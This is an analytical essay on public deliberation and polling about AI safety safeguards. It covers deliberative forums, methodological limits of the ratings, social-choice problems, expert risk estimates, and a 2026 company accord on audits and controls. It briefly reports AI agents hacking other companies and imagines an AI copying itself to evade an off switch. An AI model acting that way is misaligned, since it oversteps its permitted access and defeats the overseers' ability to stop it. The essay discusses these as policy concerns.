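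Participants learned more about terms than about how AI works. The share who could pick the correct description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51% to 79%. The share of correct answers rose only from 40% to 47% on how AI models learn, and from 12% to 13% on what data large language models use. Someone can judge a recording rule without knowing how models learn or what data they use, but that knowledge would matter more for a question about which tests a powerful system should pass.

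### Agents that ask first

AI agents are systems that plan and act for a user, for example by making a payment. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed them at the Industry-Wide Forum, which the Stanford lab organised with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for complex medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed their final approval. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

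People favour such approval even without a deliberative event. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a survey of more than a thousand people in several world regions. About eight in ten preferred systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if asking made them slower. More usefully, the forum found that approval made people willing to accept uses they would otherwise have been wary of.

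Only 46% of participants supported glasses that chose what to record and then asked permission, compared with 86% for glasses that recorded only when the user told them to. People seem to like being asked permission when the alternative is a system that acts alone, but much less when they can keep the decision entirely to themselves.

Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, said in the lab's *People Shaping AI* that more companies would join a second forum later in 2026.

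### A deliberation on Colorado's AI law

The lab's National Deliberation on AI Policies covered safeguards closer to those that legislators write. In October 2025, participants discussed proposals from a 2024 Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the law would entitle someone who received an unfavourable decision to a statement of reasons, a chance to correct the data and, if feasible, an appeal to a human. The appeal resembles the right to deal with a human that most Americans wanted in the Johns Hopkins survey.

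The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants across the United States and 52 in Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Samples of this size can detect only large effects. If support for a proposal is near 50% in the second survey, participants and controls would have to differ by about 9 points nationally, or about 18 points in Colorado, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Tracking each person's change gives more precision, but five people would still make up about a tenth of the Colorado participants.

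Colorado has since replaced the law with a version that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* describes the new version as narrower and more focused on transparency, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that it drops the original duties on how companies govern their AI systems. The deliberation is now more useful as a guide for other states considering similar rights than as a verdict on Colorado's current rules.

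### Does discussion bring people closer together?

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examined ratings of 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three of the polls covered subjects such as taxes, energy and voting, and the fourth was Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. After deliberation, the standard deviation of the ratings fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31.

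That looks like a modest movement towards agreement, but ratings can converge without any discussion. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) compared participants in two Meta forums with control groups, and measured disagreement by the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

| | 2022 forum on virtual worlds | 2023 forum on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the survey | 71 | 44 |
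| Disagreement grew among participants | 28 questions | 4 questions |
| Disagreement grew in the control group | 2 questions | 1 question |
| Median change in variance, participants | −4.0% | −9.3% |
| Median change in variance, control group | −6.8% | −5.8% |

In 2022, the people who only filled in the survey twice typically converged more than those who deliberated. In 2023, deliberation had a small additional effect. If the standard deviation in the American polls was about 3 points, it would drop by 0.09 points with a 6% fall in variance like that in the control groups. So repeating the survey could account for much of the 0.13-point fall.

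The event brought people's ratings closer together on some questions and moved them further apart on others, probably because the discussion showed people what they disagreed about. Reporting only the average change in spread would hide this difference between questions.

A smaller spread also doesn't show who changed their mind. In this invented example, five people rate a safeguard from 0 to 10, and the ratings afterwards have the same mean and standard deviation in both cases:

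| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2.83 |
| After, if everyone moves towards the middle | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1.41 |
| After, if people change places | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.41 |

In the first case, Ann is still the strongest opponent, though a milder one, while in the second she has become a supporter. Kendall's rank correlation distinguishes the two cases by comparing every pair of people. It is the share of pairs who stay in the same order minus the share who switch, so it is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

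Goyal and colleagues found more switching among participants than in the control group on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023, but the differences were small. In 2023, the typical figures imply that about 66% of pairs stayed in the same order among participants and 69% in the control group. Nearly a third of pairs in the control group switched without any briefing or discussion, which suggests that many individual ratings are unstable.

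For the same reason, some of the apparent softening of extreme views is noise. Someone who happens to choose 0 in the first survey can only stay there or move up in the second. People with extreme ratings moved towards the average in both groups, and participants did so only slightly more.

Talking to a chatbot is a much cheaper way to learn about a proposal. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 people talk with one of six AI models, either about the same proposals or, in a control group, about travel. The conversations about policy tended to move average opinions in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. But they didn't narrow the gap between the parties, and the standard deviation rose by about 0.1. This may be because people who learn from a chatbot never have to answer another person who disagrees.

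### What happens to minority views

After discussing AI glasses, 16 percent of participants still supported glasses that record without being told to, only 2 percentage points fewer than before. One argument in favour was that people with disabilities could use such glasses to interpret their surroundings without constantly granting permission. Support for and opposition to glasses that ask permission first both grew as undecided participants took sides, so opinion became more divided even though the mean rating stayed at 5.6.

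Whether a discussion group hears a minority view depends partly on luck. If a tenth of participants hold a view, a randomly chosen group of ten has about a 35% chance of including none of them, and a group of five has a 59% chance. The organisers then have to present the minority's case in the briefing, which they can do only if they knew about the objection in advance.

Group discussion also seems to influence people who stay silent. Goyal and colleagues used an AI model to classify 6,232 statements from a 2021 forum held with American colleges as opposing, neutral or supportive. Ratings rose more in groups where more of the talk was supportive, even among members who hadn't spoken on the proposal. The relationship was stronger when speakers backed up their positions with examples or anecdotes, which suggests that people responded to reasons and weren't only conforming. But the researchers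 couldn't establish cause and effect, because participants may have made up their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly.

The organisers could publish how many people strongly objected (chose 0) before and after, and how many did so both times. The categories "support" and "oppose" don't show this.

### Different years and countries

Participants in Meta's forums also said whether AI had a positive impact on their lives. The lab combined three questions into one measure:

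| Year and subject | Country | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | Brazil | 78% | 82% |
| | Spain | 66% | 75% |
| | Germany | 56% | 61% |
| | United States | 50% | 54% |
| 2024, AI agents | Nigeria | 77% | 89% |
| | Turkey | 76% | 88% |
| | Saudi Arabia | 76% | 84% |
| | India | 71% | 83% |
| | South Africa | 63% | 64% |
| 2025, AI glasses | United States | 38% | 47% |

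The share rose during every event. Americans were the least positive in both 2023 and 2025, and their figure before deliberation fell by 11.6 points between those years. The lab's report says their figure after deliberation fell by 9.7 points, but its own percentages give a fall of 7.2. With samples of 393 and 319, chance alone could nearly explain a fall of 7.2 points.

This may not be a change in the public as a whole. Over roughly the same period, Pew's random samples showed almost no change in Americans' concern about AI. The forums also covered different subjects and had different volunteers.

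### Who takes part

Few of the people organisers approach end up in the results. For the 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 4,082 people in the United States, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The organisers kept some of these as a control group and invited the other 968, of whom 393 took part and answered the final survey. At those rates, about 13% of the people interviewed would have taken part if everyone interested had been invited.

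YouGov's panel is opt-in, so this wasn't the random sample the method requires. Chang and colleagues still concluded that the results were "generalizable to the general population" because participants were representative and the firm had weighted the answers. The weights covered traits such as age, gender and education, but not interest in AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, probably a far higher share than among American adults overall in October 2023.

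The control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members had also said they were interested. It helps to show what the event changed among interested people, but not what uninterested people would have concluded. Dropout also weakens the comparison. In the United States, 61% of the control group completed the second survey, compared with 41% of those invited to the weekend event. People who attend a weekend of discussion may be more open to changing their minds.

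### Who writes the briefing and who pays

Participants can only weigh the arguments they encounter, and the organisers choose most of these. The Stanford lab uses outside reviewers to address this. For the Industry-Wide Forum, academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for accuracy and balance. At the forum on AI glasses, 87% of participants called the event valuable and over 90% agreed that everyone had a chance to take part. But 20% agreed that the discussion platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions", a high share for software that is supposed to be neutral.

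Reviewers can balance the arguments about a proposal more easily than they can change the agenda. The Industry-Wide Forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them. Neither question covers whether companies should delay releasing agents until outsiders have tested them. Meta also chose the countries for its 2023 forum.

The lab's links to the industry go beyond individual events. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) lists Stanford, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and others as core members of a consortium writing guidelines for AI agents. Cheng, Cheng and Siu present the public forums as part of the same programme and hope that they will lead to "AI-enabled collaboration rather than resistance or fear". Organisers who hope to reduce resistance to a technology have a stake in how the public's ratings of it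 change.

But the results don't consistently favour the sponsors. Participants became more positive about AI at every Meta forum, but at the one on glasses, which Meta sells, they also turned against automatic recording and against having no rules. Meta would be unlikely to have chosen that result if it had controlled the outcome. An event paid for by a consumer group or a government, with the same questions and a different briefing, would be a much better test of whether sponsorship matters.

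Once participants in a deliberative poll have learned things that most people don't know, their answers no longer represent the wider public's views, even if the poll is perfectly run. Fishkin and colleagues intend this, because they want to estimate what the public would think under better conditions. Chang and colleagues add that unchanged opinions are also informative, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. Both points are reasonable, but a company that uses the survey taken after deliberation to announce what "the public" wants should publish the earlier survey alongside it.

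Fishkin has also proposed a "Deliberation Day" on which the whole country would meet in small groups before a national election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether automated moderators like the one on Stanford's platform can reproduce the effects of meeting in person. If they can, large-scale deliberation would be more realistic.

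## What weight should public ratings have in deciding safety commitments?

Public ratings should carry a lot of weight in deciding which dangers to reduce and how much cost or delay to accept in return, but little in deciding which safeguards would work. When a large majority wants a safeguard, a company that hasn't adopted it should explain why to the public. In practice, the ratings have had little traceable influence. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 leaves out most of the safeguards that polls find popular.

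### Why the ratings should count

People who bear a risk have a claim to a say in it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the procedural justification and compares it to the American slogan "no taxation without representation". The claim is strong for AI because the people who decide on safeguards are mostly not the people who would suffer without them. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and AI developers, governments and regulators most responsible for dealing with them.

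Legislators can learn things about public opinion on AI from a poll that they can't learn from an election, since so few voters choose a candidate because of AI. Elections do already give people a say, and there is a case for still leaving the decision to legislators, who have to weigh a safeguard against everything else and answer for the result, while a survey respondent may think about it for ten seconds.

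Rules that match public wishes should also be easier to sustain, because abandoning them is embarrassing, but the evidence for this is mixed. Colorado narrowed its 2024 law on automated decisions, although the Maryland survey had found that majorities in both parties supported regulating the same kinds of decision. Popularity protects a commitment only if people notice when somebody drops it, and most people don't follow AI policy closely.

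Ratings are more reliably useful for checking what companies and politicians say the public wants. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change and "elusive" consensus had made Congress's earlier AI proposals obsolete. Consensus may well be hard to reach in Congress, but voters broadly agree, at least on whether somebody should test AI systems.

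Sponsors can already influence a poll through its wording, and ratings would become a weaker check if they had more power. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's values to bias AI systems that follow them. Similarly, if a poll on safety commitments could force a company to accept outside testing, the company would have a good reason to spend money on influencing the poll.

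### Why they shouldn't settle the matter

Public agreement that a safeguard is needed doesn't show that it works. Most voters want an off switch, but cutting the power to one data centre wouldn't stop an AI system that had copied itself to computers elsewhere. Engineers have to judge whether any mechanism achieves the aim that voters endorsed.

Defenders of the ratings can answer that experts often lack good evidence too, and that waiting for proof favours doing nothing. This is a fair reason to adopt a popular but unproven safeguard for a trial period, with a date for reviewing the results, but not to let popularity replace that review.

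Majority support also doesn't justify violating the rights of a minority. In the 2023 exercise that ranked statements about AI, one of the five most popular was a demand for controls to detect hate speech and planned violence. A company could meet that demand by scanning private conversations. The scans would wrongly flag some people, perhaps mainly those who write about violence for good reasons, such as crime novelists and victims of abuse. These people would still have a claim to privacy even if most others were happy with the scanning.

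The best answer to this objection is that most popular safeguards restrict a few very large companies, which are not a vulnerable minority. Refusing to follow the majority would also leave the decision to an even smaller group, the companies' managers. This answer is convincing for outside testing and published results, but not for scanning users' conversations. Even a popular safeguard needs a separate review of users' rights if it burdens them.

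Finally, safeguards affect many people who were never polled. Most of the polling covers American adults, who are only about 3% of the world's population, while the companies they are asked about have customers almost everywhere. Baum points out that about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and that future generations, who can't be surveyed, could vastly outnumber everyone alive today.

The interests of living people and future generations can diverge, even though people care about their children and grandchildren and a safeguard that prevents a catastrophe helps both groups. Strict rules might delay a medicine that people need now, while lax rules might create a danger that appears only in fifty years. Baum discusses measurement by proxy, in which someone who can be asked tries to speak for someone who can't. A pollster could try this cheaply by asking half the sample to answer as a person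 born in 2076 might want them to. The answers would only be guesses, but it would be useful to know if they changed the ranking.

### Three choices that no survey can avoid

Baum's 2020 paper is about a more ambitious idea than polling, namely building AI systems that take their values from society as a whole. The main argument applies equally to surveys about safeguards. Society has no single view waiting to be discovered, because the result depends on three choices:

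- **Standing:** whose views count.
- **Measurement:** how to find out what those people think.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine their views into one result.

In this invented example, a company can adopt only one of two safeguards this year, outside testing or a right to deal with a human, and it surveys 100 adults about them. Sixty rarely deal with public agencies, and they rate testing at 5 and the right to a human at 4. The other forty depend on welfare benefits, and they rate testing at 3 and the right to a human at 4.

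| What the company does | Outside testing | Right to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the 100 ratings | **4.2** | 4.0 |
| Also counts 50 customers abroad, who rate testing at 3 and the right at 4 | 3.8 | **4.0** |
| Mentions in the question that testing delays new products, so the sixty lower their rating of it to 4 | 3.6 | **4.0** |
| Ranks by the average in the less favourable of the two groups | 3.0 | **4.0** |

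Outside testing wins in the first row. Each later row changes only one of the three choices, and the right to a human wins in all of them. All four versions are defensible, so a company that made these choices after seeing the answers could choose which commitment wins.

Letting the public make these choices doesn't eliminate them, because someone must still decide who can take part in a vote on who gets to vote. Baum gives the example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

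The way researchers measure people's values can greatly affect the results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones. The estimated yearly discount ranged from −6% (valuing the future more than the present) to infinity (not valuing the future at all). Some of this variation came from differences in what people were judging, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from how the researchers asked. A safeguard against a distant danger could therefore look essential or worthless depending on the method.

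Combining people's views can fail even when everyone's answers are clear, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox after the eighteenth-century French theorist who described it. Suppose a third of people rank three safeguards in the order outside testing, published results, off switch. Another third rank them published results, off switch, testing, and the remaining third rank them off switch, testing, published results. Two thirds then prefer testing to published results, two thirds prefer published results to the off switch, and two thirds prefer the off switch to testing. Whichever safeguard the company adopts, most people would have preferred a particular alternative.

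*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes the more general problem. Later work building on the economist Kenneth Arrow established that any rule that turns individual rankings into one consistent ranking must violate some condition that seems very mild. Ratings avoid the paradox because averages can't form a cycle, but averaging them assumes that one person's 4 means the same as another's.

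The assumption that every conviction has a finite strength is hardest to defend for what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade against anything else. One person may believe that the government must never stop a company from publishing software, and another that nobody may ever release a system that could kill people. On a five-point scale these convictions become a 1 and a 5, and four people with a mild opposing preference can outweigh either of them. As Baum says, treating such convictions as finite distorts these people's views, but a survey that let anyone's rating count as infinite would be useless.

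*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* suggests looking for principles that people can agree on through voting, discussion and civic engagement, instead of continuously adding up their views. A vote also needs an electorate and a way of counting, so it still involves Baum's three choices, but they are at least made in public, where people can argue about them.

Baum concludes that following society's views can at most reduce how much designers impose their own. That is right, but the reduction is still worthwhile. A company could choose its sample, wording and scoring rule in advance, then publish the rankings that the main alternatives would produce. If one safeguard ranks first under nearly all of them, the company can't plausibly dismiss the result as a product of the method.

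### What experts can add

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see one another's answers and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks for the next five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The table compares their ratings with public opinion, but only roughly, because pollsters asked the public about worries and policies rather than severity.

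| Subject | The public | The experts |
|---|---|---|
| People misusing AI | 52% worry more about this than about autonomous AI agents | Weapons and cyberattacks are among the five most severe risks |
| AI acting on its own | 33% worry more about this | Dangerous capabilities, which could cause harm with or without misuse, share the top severity score (3.49) |
| Companies racing each other | 77% want US companies to slow down or stop | Competitive dynamics share the top severity score (3.49) |
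| Concentration of power | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | Among the five most severe |
| Jobs | About 80% call protecting the workforce highly important | Outside the top five, but a catastrophe remains more than 10% likely even with extra precautions |
| Personal data | Among the three most important issues for Just Capital's respondents | Outside the top five |

The public and the experts agree more than one might expect, and the public's worries are not obviously misplaced. Personal data may be an exception, since the public ranks it higher than the experts do. Both groups could still be right, because a harm can be common and unpleasant without being catastrophic.

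The experts contribute estimates that a lay panel can't. They thought that if companies and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks would have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five would, although every risk stayed above 5%. So the experts believed precautions would help considerably. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures are averages of the experts' beliefs, and people who study AI risks for a living presumably take those risks more seriously than other specialists do.

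Expert ratings also contain value judgements. The study counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. Treating these thresholds as equal implies a value of $100,000 per death, whereas US regulators typically use more than $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Experts' knowledge of how AI models work doesn't qualify them to set that value for everyone else.

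It helps to separate the questions of fact in a decision from the questions of value. Suppose that three months of outside testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. Experts should estimate those three figures. Whether the reduction is worth a three-month wait is a question of value, and researchers could put it to the public directly in a conjoint experiment. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik) draws a related distinction between moral aggregation, which combines values and uncertain facts, and social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. An average rating combines only people's views, so someone still has to combine values with the uncertain facts.

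Seth Baum argues that judging whether a crowd gives "better results" requires a standard that the crowd itself can't supply. This is his answer to people who would cite the wisdom of crowds to defend the ratings on factual questions too. The obvious standard for safeguards is whether they prevent accidents, which a poll taken beforehand can't measure.

### What the companies promised

The September accord is the most important test so far of whether safety commitments match what the public wants. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, outside auditors to assess those controls, and board committees to review the reports.

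President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as saying the companies are "really going to be policing each other". However, Rugaber and colleagues report that the accord's text says turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

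On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* is less firm about the board committees, which the companies "will aim to" convene by the same day. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

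| Safeguard the public favours | Is it in the accord? |
|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Partly. Auditors check a company's controls, which is not the same as testing each new model before its release. |
| Published test results | No. The auditors report to the company's own board. |
| Government power to block a release | No. |
| Human control | Partly. The controls should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, but there is no promise of an off switch. |
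| Right to deal with a human | No. |
| Slower development | No. |

A June 2026 executive order partly fills one gap. It asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Participation is also voluntary, and the order creates no licensing or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The order would give the government's testers no power to stop a release if they found something alarming.

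The accord's omissions don't prove that the companies ignored the public. Governments would mostly have to grant the right to deal with a human in a court or benefits office, and no company can give the government a legal veto. But each signatory could publish its test results now. Publishing them had as much support in Verasight's poll as independent review, so this omission is the hardest to excuse.

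Five of the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have made similar promises before. They were among 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, including testing by outsiders and public reports on safety evaluations. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Microsoft and Amazon also signed then, but did not sign in 2026.

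Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far companies had kept those promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (equivalent to 25 of the 30 items), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four items). The average score for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy) was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

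The researchers counted only public evidence, so a company with a low score may still have kept its word. It may have good security, for example, but keep the details from potential thieves. A company with a high score could have done the same things without signing, so its score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. The study shows most clearly that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept their commitments or whether the commitments had made a difference. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business and include evidence that the public can check, such as a report after six months on what each company has done.

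The 2026 accord does better than its predecessor on dates and auditing, but it may not produce any more public evidence unless the companies publish what the auditors find. A six-month report would be due at the end of March 2027. The public seems to want this kind of evidence. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the accord, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

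### Can any commitment be traced to public input?

Public opinion probably helped to produce the accord. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting, held five weeks before the midterm elections, as an effort to address Americans' fears about AI. But the meeting also followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies, and several signatories had themselves called for a slower pace. Nobody has pointed to a survey result that led to a particular promise in the text.

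The clearest link between public input and a company's rules comes from OpenAI. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge alternative answers to sensitive requests. It then compared their judgements with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and kept others.

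Outsiders can compare the old and new versions of the Model Spec and see what changed. This makes the revision better than the company's response to the 2023 ranking exercise, which set no deadline for action. Anthropic also produced a visible result when it trained a model on public principles, though only in a research model.

Both projects were about how a chatbot should answer. Participants could not ask for a delayed release or an outside audit, which would cost a company far more than rewording a paragraph. OpenAI also decided for itself which disagreements to act on. A company can more easily accept public input on a chatbot's behavior than on its own freedom to release products, so these projects don't show that companies would follow the public on safeguards.

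To make its safety commitments traceable, a company could state which decision the survey would inform before running it, then list every safeguard that won broad support and note whether it adopted each one and why. The six signatories could do this by January 31, when their minimum standards are due, starting with the off switch and the publication of test results.
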